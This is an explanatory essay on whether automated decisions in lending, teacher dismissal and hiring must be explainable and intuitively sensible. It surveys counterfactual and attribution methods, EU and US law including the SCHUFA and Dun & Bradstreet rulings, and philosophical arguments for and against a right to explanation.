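# Must AI decisions make intuitive sense to ordinary people, and can intuition judge whether they are ethical?

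## What it means for a decision to be explainable and to make intuitive sense

An automated decision is one that a computer model makes about a person, or that rests largely on such a model's output. Banks use these models to grant or refuse loans, employers to sift job applications, and schools to detect cheating. A decision is explainable if somebody can say what produced it. It makes intuitive sense, or is intuitively plausible, if it seems reasonable before anyone has argued for it. A decision can have the first property without the second. For example, a bank might be able to explain why its model refused a loan, yet the refusal might still seem unreasonable. Public debate often treats the two properties as one.

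### A refused loan

Suppose a woman who earns £30,000 a year asks her bank for a loan of £10,000. She already uses 80 per cent of the limit on her credit cards. The bank enters these three facts into a model, and the model returns 0.64, an estimated 64 per cent chance that she will repay. The bank lends only to applicants who score above 0.70, so it refuses her. She is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. Her income, the amount of the loan and her credit use are the features, and 0.70 is the cut-off.

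The bank wants to know whether the applicant would repay, but it cannot observe that. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, use lending to distinguish two senses of a "correct" decision. Let y be 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not. In the first sense, the correct decision matches y. But lenders have to work from features, so let p(x) be the true probability that someone with features x repays, and let τ be the cut-off. In the second sense, the bank decides correctly if it approves exactly those applicants for whom p(x) is greater than τ, even though some of them will default. The bank does not know p(x) either, so it applies its model's estimate to its own record of her features. It can therefore refuse her wrongly because she would have repaid despite a low probability of doing so, because the model misjudges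 people like her, or because somebody mistyped her income. The bank also chooses the cut-off, which determines how many good risks it turns away to avoid bad ones. Freiesleben and colleagues call that an ethical choice.

A learning algorithm, rather than a person, writes the model's rule. The bank gathers records of past loans, each listing the borrower's features and whether the borrower repaid, and the algorithm searches them for a rule that links the features to repayment. A decision tree, one common kind of model, sorts borrowers with a series of yes-or-no questions. Developers keep back some of the past cases to test the finished rule, since a rule can fit the cases it learned from very well by picking up coincidences that don't hold for other cases. Freiesleben and colleagues trained two trees on a public set of 1,000 German credit records, 700 of them good risks and 300 bad. A tree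 limited to three questions per borrower classified 73 per cent of the held-back cases correctly. A tree with no limit asked up to sixteen questions and classified 68 per cent correctly, which is worse than calling every applicant a good risk.

### Four complaints about a rule

The refused applicant may object that she cannot understand the decision, which could mean several things. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas set out four of them, extending a classification by the researcher Jenna Burrell. A rule may be secret, need specialist knowledge, be inscrutable or be nonintuitive. Selbst and Barocas argue that only the last two really set machine learning apart from older ways of deciding.

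The bank may not tell the applicant that a model scored her, or it may tell her about the model but keep its workings secret. Firms have reasons to withhold the workings, since a scoring method can be a valuable trade secret and applicants who knew the details might manipulate their figures. But she would know just as little if a loan officer had used a confidential rulebook. Publishing the model's source code wouldn't help her much unless she could read it, and many decisions made without computers also depend on expert knowledge that the people affected may not have.

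A rule is inscrutable when its parts are so many, so complex and so dependent on one another that a person who has the whole of it in view still cannot follow it. The test that Selbst and Barocas use, which they take from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, is whether someone can run the model in their head and work out what it would return for a given applicant. Four mathematical properties make this easier:

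- Linearity: every additional £1,000 of income adds the same amount to the score.
- Monotonicity: additional income always moves the score in the same direction.
- Continuity: a small change in income never makes the score jump.
- Low dimensionality: the model has three features, say, and not five hundred.

A credit-scoring system that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980 lacked all four. It gave 39 points to applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 to those who had been there between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 to those in the next band, up to nearly three and a half years. The score did not return to 39 until an applicant had lived there for seven and a half years. A patient reader can keep this one feature in mind, but nobody could keep track of several dozen like it, each altering the effect of the others.

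The residence points also prompt a different complaint, because even someone who has memorized them may wonder why they are assigned that way. Selbst and Barocas call a rule nonintuitive when people can see which statistical relationship it rests on but cannot make sense of why that relationship holds. Their example comes from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who predicted that marketers would choose which style of shoe to advertise to people based on the fruit they usually eat at breakfast. People could see that the choice of shoe depended on the fruit, but they would have no idea why the two were related.

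They distinguish "nonintuitive" from two similar words. A "counterintuitive" result is the opposite of what people expect, and an "unintuitive" one is surprising but easy to understand once somebody explains it. A result is "nonintuitive" when intuition gives people no expectation either way. Ohm's marketer, for example, has no expectation about whether grapefruit eaters like sandals.

Such a rule can be very short. Suppose the bank's whole model is to approve anyone who earns £25,000 or more, unless they buy more pears than apples. The applicant earns enough but buys more pears, so the bank turns her down. The rule is public, and anyone could apply it without training. Suppose it also did well on the held-back cases. She would know exactly how the bank had decided, but not why buying pears should bear on repayment. Selbst and Barocas point out that a simple model can still have this problem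 unless its developers also restrict it to features with an evident connection to the outcome.

A real model, the sixteen-level decision tree that Freiesleben and colleagues trained on the German records, refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. This is counterintuitive in the sense above, because most people expect a larger loan to be harder to get. The tree's poor test score is a separate reason to distrust it. The pear rule gives no such reason, since it is assumed to have passed its test, and a rule is not mistaken merely because it is nonintuitive.

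Models based on causes can also produce strange rules like these, though critics often blame such rules on "mere correlation" and want causal models instead. A person's behavior may depend on mood, sleep and food as well as rational choice, and Selbst and Barocas observe that careful experiments can uncover causes as unexpected as any correlation. On this view, people who ask for a causal model are often asking for a familiar story, which may be false. Social scientists call the quality these people find missing "face validity", the subjective sense that a measure is credible because it fits what one already believes.

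People can't judge whether a rule makes sense until they can read it, so an inscrutable model has to be made readable first. Even then, its rule may not make intuitive sense, like the pear rule.

### What there is to explain, and to whom

A bank that agrees to explain its decisions must still choose what to explain. It can describe the general rule, for instance by publishing the tree or the table of points. It can explain a single outcome, for instance by telling an applicant that her credit use was too high. Or it can describe how the rule was built, including which past loans went into it, why the cut-off is 0.70, and which other models the developers tried and dropped. Selbst and Barocas call the first kind of explanation logic-based and the second outcome-based. Computer scientists make a similar distinction between global explanations, which cover a model's behaviour for every possible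 applicant, and local ones, which cover a single case or a few.

An explanation can account well for a particular decision but poorly for the rule behind it, or the reverse. Taylor imagined a lender that adds up points for eight features and refuses an applicant who falls one point short. A slightly better value on any of the eight would have got her the loan, so an honest list of the main reasons would include all eight and be of little use to her. A short description of the rule, along with the fact that she missed by one point, would be useful. If the model instead had several hundred interacting features, no description of the rule would be simple enough for her to grasp, but it might still be possible to name a few things that counted against her. She would be unwise to generalise from them, because a similar applicant may have been refused on quite different grounds.

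Explaining how a model was developed is a separate matter, because most of that process isn't recorded in the finished model. The tree includes a question about the size of the loan, but it doesn't show why anyone chose to include it. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document such choices.

A good explanation depends on its audience as much as on what is being explained. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, distinguish a system's developers, the professionals who work alongside it and the people its outputs affect, and add that explanations may also serve to satisfy the law. In the loan case, a developer wants to find out where the model fails, a loan officer has to decide whether to rely on the score, and the applicant wants to know about her own loan. A regulator wants to know whether the bank is treating applicants lawfully, and the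 public may ask whether banks should use such a model at all.

An explanation that helps one of these people can mislead another. Most explanation methods build a simplified copy of the model. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare such copies to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An engineer knows roughly where the copy fails. A lay person, meaning here someone without training in statistics, machine learning or the field of the decision, will probably mistake the copy for the model itself.

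Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use the word "justification" only for the argument that a model should be used on a whole population, an argument that covers the model's reliability and fairness. Ordinary people cannot be expected to test a model's reliability themselves. Experts have to produce that evidence, and the public is entitled to an assurance that it exists and meets a proper standard. But when an applicant disputes her own refusal, the burden shifts to her to find the error.

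### Two methods and two uses

Two methods of explaining single outcomes come up throughout the debate. A counterfactual explanation states a change in a person's data that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, introduced it with an applicant much like the one above: her income was £30,000 and the bank refused her, and had it been £45,000 the bank would have offered the loan. A computer can find such statements by search, without anyone inspecting the inside of the model. In the notation that Mittelstadt and colleagues reproduce, the search looks for altered data c that solve

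min over c, max over λ: λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

where x is the applicant's actual data, f(c) is the model's output for the altered data, T is the score she needs and d measures how far c lies from x. The first term forces the search towards the target score and the second keeps the change small. There is usually more than one answer. Less credit use might have done as well as more income, and which change counts as smallest depends on how one chooses to measure distance.

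Feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to the output. LIME generates many hypothetical applicants who differ slightly from the real one, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum whose weights serve as the explanation. Methods based on Shapley values, an idea from game theory, average the effect of adding a feature over the possible combinations of the others. Both approaches need a point of comparison. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that one can measure the importance of a salary only against some other salary, and it is unclear which one to use. An explanation of either type is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, but a list of weights can look convincing without being faithful.

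The applicant can use an explanation to seek recourse or to contest the decision. In seeking recourse, she takes the refusal as correct and changes her own situation to get a better decision next time, for example by paying down her cards. In contesting the decision, she suspects it was mistaken or unjustified and tries to show that the bank should reverse it. Huang and Grote show that these two uses require different information. She can't act on "If you were three years younger, we would have approved you", but it might be excellent grounds for a complaint. Advice about her card balance gives her something to do but doesn't show whether the bank treated her properly.

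### Two questions

"Intuition" here means a judgement, about facts or values, that comes without explicit reasoning. Most people will doubt that the pear rule predicts default, and many will also feel that a bank should not refuse someone over fruit. The two reactions come together, but test data could settle only the first. A decision's ethical quality is how it fares on harm, fairness, respect for persons and legitimacy, which is distinct from people's intuitions about it.

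The first question is whether automated decisions must be explainable to the people they affect and to the public. The second is whether the fact that a decision does or doesn't make intuitive sense is evidence of how ethical it is. Selbst and Barocas argue that people tend to move from the first question to the second without noticing. But answering yes to the first doesn't settle the second. Even if the bank owed the applicant a full explanation and gave her one, she would still have to find out whether it had treated her fairly.

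## What the law requires to be explained, and to whom

The law can require two things of automated decisions. The first is that the person affected can understand an explanation of what the model did. The second, which is rarer, is that the rule itself makes sense, so that a bank could not rely on fruit purchases merely because they predict repayment. European data protection law imposes the first requirement. American credit law imposes a weaker version of it, and American regulators have at times pressed banks to meet the second.

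### How Europe came to have a right to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person request human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her, on request, to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to be told how the processing is likely to affect her. Article 12 requires the answer to be concise, intelligible, easy to access and in plain language.

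None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation, but recital 71, in the preamble, lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards a person should have. Courts use recitals to interpret a regulation, but recitals are not binding by themselves, and scholars argued for several years over whether the regulation created such a right. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, told computer scientists that it would. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the legislators had deliberately left the right out of the binding text. They also argued that Article 15 promised only a general account of how a system works, which a firm could write before it had decided anybody's case. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful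 Information and the Right to Explanation*, responded that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

Before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, reached that dispute, it had to decide who owes the information. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, a lender had turned down a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores German consumers. She asked SCHUFA what it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the decisions. The German court hearing the case saw that OQ might not get an explanation from either firm. SCHUFA would not owe her one if only the lender made a decision, and the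 lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score as an automated decision whenever a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to deal with someone. But the law firm Arthur Cox points out in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the ruling did not settle how much a person can demand to know under Article 15(1)(h).

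### What the explanation must contain

That question arose in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the score it sent her showed very good credit standing. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this did not tell her enough, but the agency added nothing. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the city refused because it considered that the agency had already met its obligation.

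A second Austrian court then appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert's minimum list was long:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the agency had assigned to her on each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value.

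To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted the agency to hand over the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and the six months after hers. The Austrian court thought nothing less would show whether the agency's account was true, and it asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

The CJEU began with the phrase "meaningful information", whose adjective differs between language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese words suggest usefulness, the Romanian word relevance, and the English and German words both intelligibility and a certain value. The Court read these senses as complementary. It then considered the purpose of Article 15(1)(h) and took much the same position as Selbst and Powles. For automated decisions, the article's main purpose is to let a person use her right to give her view and contest the outcome, which she cannot do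 properly without understanding the reasons. The Court concluded that the article gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it reached in her case, which settles the older debate in EU law.

CK can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation therefore has to be faithful, in the sense used in the previous section. The answer she received does not qualify, because the account did not match the result. If the agency really had produced two different results for her, it had to explain why.

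The explanation must also be short enough to follow, so the Court held that the formula the expert had insisted on was not an adequate answer. Merely handing over an algorithm would not satisfy the GDPR, nor would describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. A firm with a complicated model must still find a way to tell the person which of her data it used and how. A bank that published only the sixteen-level tree from the previous section would probably fail this test, even though it would have disclosed everything.

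The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. The suggestion fits poorly with the purpose the Court had just given for the right, since Huang and Grote found that such explanations are more useful for recourse than for contesting a decision. The judges left it to the national court to decide whether one would be enough in CK's case.

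Trade secrets can limit the right to an explanation, but they don't override it. A firm that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court held it incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case. CK may therefore get an explanation she can understand but cannot verify. In that case, someone with access to the formula has to check it for her.

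### When the right begins

The German courts have since applied all this to SCHUFA. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided four cases brought by consumers who wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored them. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports from the written judgments that in 2023 SCHUFA had sent each of them a letter with the data it stored and a table of the scores it had passed to clients in the previous twelve months. The table gave each score's date and value, the estimated probability that the person would meet their obligations, and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or the length of the credit history. According to Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, the claimants still lacked insight into the procedure that had produced these numbers.

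SCHUFA won its appeals, and the cases went back to the appeal court in Dresden, but the reasoning was less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. Rijo writes that if a score really decided whether a firm would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against one another, and that it cannot refuse merely by calling the method a business secret. The letters of 2023 would then not be enough, though Hesse (2026) notes in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that the Dresden court still has to determine exactly what else SCHUFA must disclose.

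The claimants had to show that the score was decisive, which a refused customer can hardly prove without seeing inside the bank. The Federal Court of Justice therefore held that courts will presume the score was decisive if SCHUFA passed it to a firm and the firm made an adverse decision at around the same time. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary on the rulings, Hubrig (2026) welcomes this presumption, which she calls the lightning-and-thunder rule. But she objects strongly to the other half of the judgment, which denies any deeper explanation to people who want to know how the scoring works but have not yet been refused a loan or a flat. She thinks this reduces a right of self-determination to a tool for limiting damage after the event.

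Hubrig's objection is strong if the right exists so that citizens can examine the systems that score them. It is weaker if the right exists, as the CJEU mainly held, so that people can contest decisions, because a person who hasn't been the subject of a decision has nothing to contest. Article 15(1)(h) leaves a little room for her reading because it requires the information "at least" in cases of automated decision-making. Her complaint also shows how limited the European right is in answering the public's questions about scoring, as opposed to an applicant's.

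SCHUFA may have changed its scoring model because of pressure to explain it. Blasek (2025), in slides for a German legal conference, counted more than 250 criteria behind SCHUFA's six industry scores, and quoted a reference to over a hundred criteria, some of which were hard to explain. In spring 2026 SCHUFA began moving to a new score with twelve criteria. It presents this score as transparent, but Hubrig is suspicious of it. A new provision on scoring in the German Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026.

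### Newer duties on lenders and on users of AI

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, Directive 2023/2225, has applied since the same day. When a lender uses automated processing to help assess a consumer's creditworthiness, Article 18(8) lets the consumer ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also state their view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. These rights apply more widely than Article 22 of the GDPR, because they require only that the assessment "involves" automated processing, and the applicant does not have to show that a score determined the decision. However, it is the lender that must give the explanation, and a lender that buys its scores may know no more about their weighting than OQ's lender did.

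The EU's AI Act adds a right that reaches beyond credit. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, describe three layers of duties for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring. The developer must document the system's design and performance. It must also tell the organisation using the system how to interpret the outputs and what the system's limits are. Under Article 86, that organisation must then give the people affected "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Only this last layer serves the people affected, since the first two are for regulators and professionals. Like the credit directive, Article 86 can apply when a person makes the final decision based on a system's output.

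Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk. Article 86 depends on that definition, so a postponement would affect the right to an explanation as well as developers' duties.

### Explanations that comply and do not inform

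An explanation can meet a legal standard without helping its reader understand the decision. The City of Vienna thought CK had received everything the law required, even though she had a good score and did not know why she had been refused. Part of the reason is that the law does not require explanations to be tailored to each reader. Sovrano and colleagues observe that a legal explanation need not suit a particular person's way of thinking or even be in their language, and that the law may direct it at an "average" customer or patient. The person who receives it may understand less than the average customer does.

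The available explanation methods are another weakness. Sovrano and colleagues reviewed the literature on ten of them and scored each from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability, which means giving similar explanations for similar cases. Exact Shapley-value attribution and DiCE, a widely used program for generating counterfactuals, both scored 5 for naming only features that influenced the output, while LIME scored 2. LIME and DiCE each scored only 1 for stability. The scores are expert judgements that the researchers drafted with a chatbot and then revised, and they are meaningful only for comparing the ten methods. DiCE's low stability score still matters, because a counterfactual is the only form of explanation that the CJEU suggested by name, or nearly so. Two refused applicants with almost identical finances could receive quite different advice about what would have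 changed the result. Even if both letters were accurate, neither applicant would learn much about the rule used to refuse them.

American law has an older version of the same problem. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It may not just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on Regulation B says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her, so Taylor's imaginary lender, with its eight features, would normally list half of the reasons that mattered.

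A lender must also choose which reasons count as principal, and the commentary accepts more than one method. The lender may compare the applicant's points on each feature with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 15 for credit use. If those who just passed average 30 and 22, she falls short by 10 points on income and 7 on credit use, so income is the main reason. If all applicants average 32 and 30, she falls short by 12 on income and 15 on credit use, so credit use is the main reason. The lender may lawfully list either first, and an applicant who acted only on the first reason would work on her income in one case and her credit use in the other.

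### When the rule itself must make sense

Under the commentary on Regulation B, a lender must disclose the actual reasons for a refusal even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of her car as an example. The lender need not tell her how or why the factor counted against her. So a bank using the pear rule could satisfy the duty to give reasons by sending a notice that read "fruit purchases".

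The demand that decisions make intuitive sense comes from a different part of American law, discrimination law. *Keeping Fintech Fair* (2017), an article by the Federal Reserve official Carol Evans in the Fed's compliance bulletin for banks, lists questions lenders should ask before using new kinds of data. One is whether the data have a "nexus" with creditworthiness. Some data clearly do, because they concern how people handle their financial obligations. Evans warned that the more speculative the connection, the greater the risk under fair lending law.

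The warning exists because a feature with no evident link to repayment may predict it only by standing in for race, national origin or another characteristic that lenders may not use. A feature's strangeness therefore matters legally as a warning sign of discrimination. The pear rule would attract attention under this guidance. A bank could defend the rule with evidence that it worked and did not disadvantage any protected group, but the bank would have to gather that evidence, which nobody would be likely to request for a rule based on income.

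In 2026, the duty to give reasons had a firmer basis in American law than the nexus question. The duty is in the statute, so no agency can withdraw it. The nexus question came from a nonbinding bulletin, and much of its importance came from disparate-impact liability, under which a lender can break the law through a neutral-looking practice that falls harder on a protected group without adequate business justification. In April 2025 a presidential order told federal agencies to stop giving priority to enforcing such liability, and that November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now administers Regulation B, proposed to remove it from the regulation. Deliberately using a stand-in feature to discriminate is unlawful with or without that change, but a lender with no such intention has less reason than it had in 2017 to worry about whether its features make sense.

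European law has touched on the same question without using the word "nexus". The German scoring rule in force at the time of the SCHUFA case, which the CJEU set out in its judgment, required the data behind a score to be "demonstrably relevant" on the basis of a scientifically recognised statistical method. The pear rule could pass that test, since it is a test of prediction. But the German rule also forbade scores based only on address data, however well addresses might predict default. The new credit directive goes further by requiring lenders to assess consumers on their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and by barring them from drawing on social networks. Spending at the greengrocer's is an expense and might qualify, but it is much harder to argue that a preference for pears over apples does.

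## The argument that people are owed explanations they can understand

A legislature can create, narrow or abolish a right to an explanation, so European and American law cannot settle whether institutions owe people explanations. Philosophers have given two main arguments that they do. The first is that an individual has to understand an institution's decisions to look after her own interests. The second is that citizens as a body have to be able to see how others exercise power over them. People often conflate the two arguments, although they call for different explanations for different audiences.

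### Teachers dismissed on a score

In 2009 Washington, D.C., set out to improve its schools by scoring teachers with IMPACT, a model built by the firm Mathematica Policy Research, and used the scores to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher who had seen colleagues dismissed, asked how the city could justify judging people by "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

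Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from cases like this one. She takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon the idea that a right is a limit on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion, and that what justifies the limit is the harm people would suffer without it. Limits have costs too, so a proposed right has to pass several tests. Applied to explanation, the argument runs as follows:

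1. People have a weighty and widespread interest in "informed self-advocacy".
2. Institutions whose decisions people cannot understand are a standing threat to that interest.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do.
4. The cost is tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject a requirement to explain.
5. People therefore have a right to explanations from those institutions.

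Vredenburgh uses "informed self-advocacy" to mean the ability to have a say in what the rules are, plan one's conduct to do well under them, and get mistakes corrected. The dismissed teachers could not tell the city that it was measuring the wrong thing, adjust their teaching to meet the standard, or show that a particular score was wrong. Vredenburgh compares people in their position to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the state arrests and eventually executes without ever telling him the charge.

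The interest matters more in some settings than in others. Vredenburgh limits the right to hierarchies that people cannot reasonably avoid, either because they coerce people, as courts do, or because they distribute goods such as jobs and credit that are very hard to go without. In such a hierarchy, the people at the top make the rules but know little about the lives of those below, who know little about the rules, so both abuse and honest error are likely. Punishment is not legitimate if the person had no chance to learn what would lead to it, and competition for a job is not fair if only some of the candidates know what the employer is looking for.

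The argument applies whether or not a computer makes the decision. A welfare office with a thick rulebook can be as hard to understand as a neural network, and the right would apply to both. Vredenburgh can therefore answer one objection in *No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg 2025), that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions elsewhere in public policy. But a right that covers every powerful institution is also more burdensome to honour, which makes the fourth premise harder to defend.

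### Whether explanations protect people best

Vredenburgh asks what information people would need to advocate for themselves, and uses the answer to work out what a right to explanation should contain. Someone who wants to comment on a rule, or dispute how an official applied it, needs a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for it. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on repealing net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all traffic equally. Vredenburgh observes that if the agency had only asked people whether providers should treat all data equally, many would not have known what the question meant or what to consider when answering it.

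Someone who wants to plan needs a causal explanation, an account of what people in general can do to bring about the result the institution wants. It would tell the loan applicant which habits make borrowers more likely to repay and which of those habits the bank's rule rewards. If she follows it, she becomes more likely to repay, whereas following a counterfactual explanation may only make her look like a better risk.

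On this account, Washington owed its teachers an explanation of what IMPACT measured, its reasons for thinking that good teachers score well, and evidence about which ways of teaching raise the score. It did not owe them the computer code or a record of every step in the calculation.

People may not need even this much, since evidence of wrongdoing is easier to produce than an explanation and may serve the same purpose. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, although no employer had explained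 its decision.

Vredenburgh replies by imagining other Kyles whose fathers are not lawyers. Most of them would not have complained, because a lay person often can't tell that the use of a particular feature is objectionable. For example, some employers use applicants' credit scores to judge trustworthiness, though it is doubtful that the scores are a good proxy for it. An applicant who learns only that she was rejected because of her credit score is unlikely to know what the employer took it to indicate, so she doesn't know what to dispute.

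The reply is only partly convincing. Other people in Kyle's position have no lawyer in the family, and the obvious remedy is to get them one, but that lawyer would also need to know why the employer relied on the test. CK's case in Austria shows the difficulty. Her good credit score was evidence that something had gone wrong, but without an explanation of the rating, neither she nor anyone acting for her could say what.

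Karlan and Kugelberg are much more doubtful. They consider a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on the idea that government must give citizens reasons they can share, and a right to a higher-level account of a whole automated system. They argue that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure the benefits people want from it. They concede that an explanation will sometimes be the only way to catch an unjustified decision about an individual, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right.

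Under Vredenburgh's test, an arrangement must be justifiable to each person. Telling a teacher whom the city wrongly dismissed that few others were in her position does not justify the arrangement to her. But the arrangement must also be justifiable to the people who would pay for explanations that make no difference. Nobody knows how rare cases like the teacher's are, because an institution that explains nothing leaves no record of the errors an explanation would have revealed.

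### Whether anyone can supply explanations that people can use

Vredenburgh herself raises a dilemma for the fourth premise. A short, general explanation is easy to produce but may be too vague to help anybody. An explanation tailored to a particular person would help that person, but institutions would have to collect a great deal of data and document every decision in detail to produce it. She proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules and giving people free expert help in using it.

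Her best evidence that a general description can be enough is Robodebt, an Australian system that sent welfare claimants automated demands for repayment. It spread a person's annual income evenly over every fortnight. If a casual worker earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, averaging made it look as if the worker had earned A$500 a fortnight while claiming. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their debts were mistaken, even though nobody had explained how the system calculated the figure in their own notice.

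But Robodebt was an easy case because its rule fits into one sentence. For a model with hundreds of interacting features, the high-level description has to come from a simplified copy of the model, which introduces errors. Vredenburgh calls explanation techniques for algorithms "possible and cheap", but this is too optimistic, since Sovrano and colleagues rated some of the common ones poorly for faithfulness and stability. She does accept that some processes can be explained only abstractly and somewhat inaccurately. She would forbid such a process if it imposes harms or withholds things people are entitled to, and they have no opportunity to learn how to comply with it. If it distributes benefits, as hiring does, she would accept a rougher explanation as long as it left the candidates on an equal footing.

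The philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that the explanations people want exist at all. She accepts that one can at least partly explain an event by naming a difference-maker, something without which the event would not have happened. But it is an open question whether anyone can reliably find difference-makers for the decisions of very complex models. Even a correct difference-maker may not explain enough. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a mortgage because she lacked a long history of borrowing. That may be true, but a long history might count because it indicates responsible use of credit, or merely because it correlates with being well off. The second basis is arguably less fair, and to know which one applied, the applicant needs to know why the history counted. Taylor thinks it makes no more sense to ask an automated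 system for its reasons than to ask a cloud why it rained on her.

For single decisions, the objection about difference-makers is the weaker of the two. A bank can find a difference-maker by rerunning its model with altered data, however complicated the model is. Huang and Grote also cite work showing that counterfactual explanations can capture what made the difference under certain conditions.

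The objection about reasons is more serious, but under Vredenburgh's proposed right, the people who chose to use the machine owe the reasons, not the machine. Taylor anticipates this reply and answers that companies usually conceal their reasons too, but that is the practice a right to explanation would change. Her objection is strongest when there is no further reason to disclose. If an algorithm selected borrowing history because it predicted repayment, and nobody at the bank knows why it does, the bank can honestly say only that it predicts repayment. Somebody would have to study borrowers to find out whether responsibility or wealth explains the prediction. Vredenburgh acknowledges that causal explanations require social science, which makes them much more expensive to produce than a printout from the algorithm.

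Taylor adds that a serious right to explanation would mean overhauling banking, medicine, policing and much else, with more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. Vredenburgh points to existing duties as evidence that the burden is bearable. American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, and British guidance says employers should have clear disciplinary rules and record why they act. Those duties are much lighter than what Taylor describes, so they show that a modest right is bearable but not whether an ambitious one would be.

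Taylor would rather judge automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act, whatever the cause. She admits it is unclear how well this would serve all the purposes for which people want explanations. Statistics on IMPACT might have shown that many good teachers lost their jobs because of it, but a teacher could not have used them to find out whether she was one of them.

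### Free experts

Even an accurate explanation may not help the person who receives it. Huang and Grote report an argument by Grote and Paulo (2025) that interpreting algorithmic explanations correctly takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field. Lay people can't be assumed to have these, so they are unlikely to understand the logic of a decision well enough to use it. Counterfactual explanations are a partial exception. Psychologists find that children learn to reason about how the past could have gone differently sometime between the ages of five and twelve, though counterfactuals are easy to follow partly because they leave so much out.

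Vredenburgh's answer is that institutions should provide free experts and advocates so that people don't have to manage alone. When Indiana tried out automated welfare decisions, claimants received notices that gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason for refusal. A state senator complained that they could previously have phoned a caseworker to find out which document was missing or which line they had forgotten to sign. Experts and advocates could do this kind of work. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could, for example if dozens of people like Kyle Behm come to the same office.

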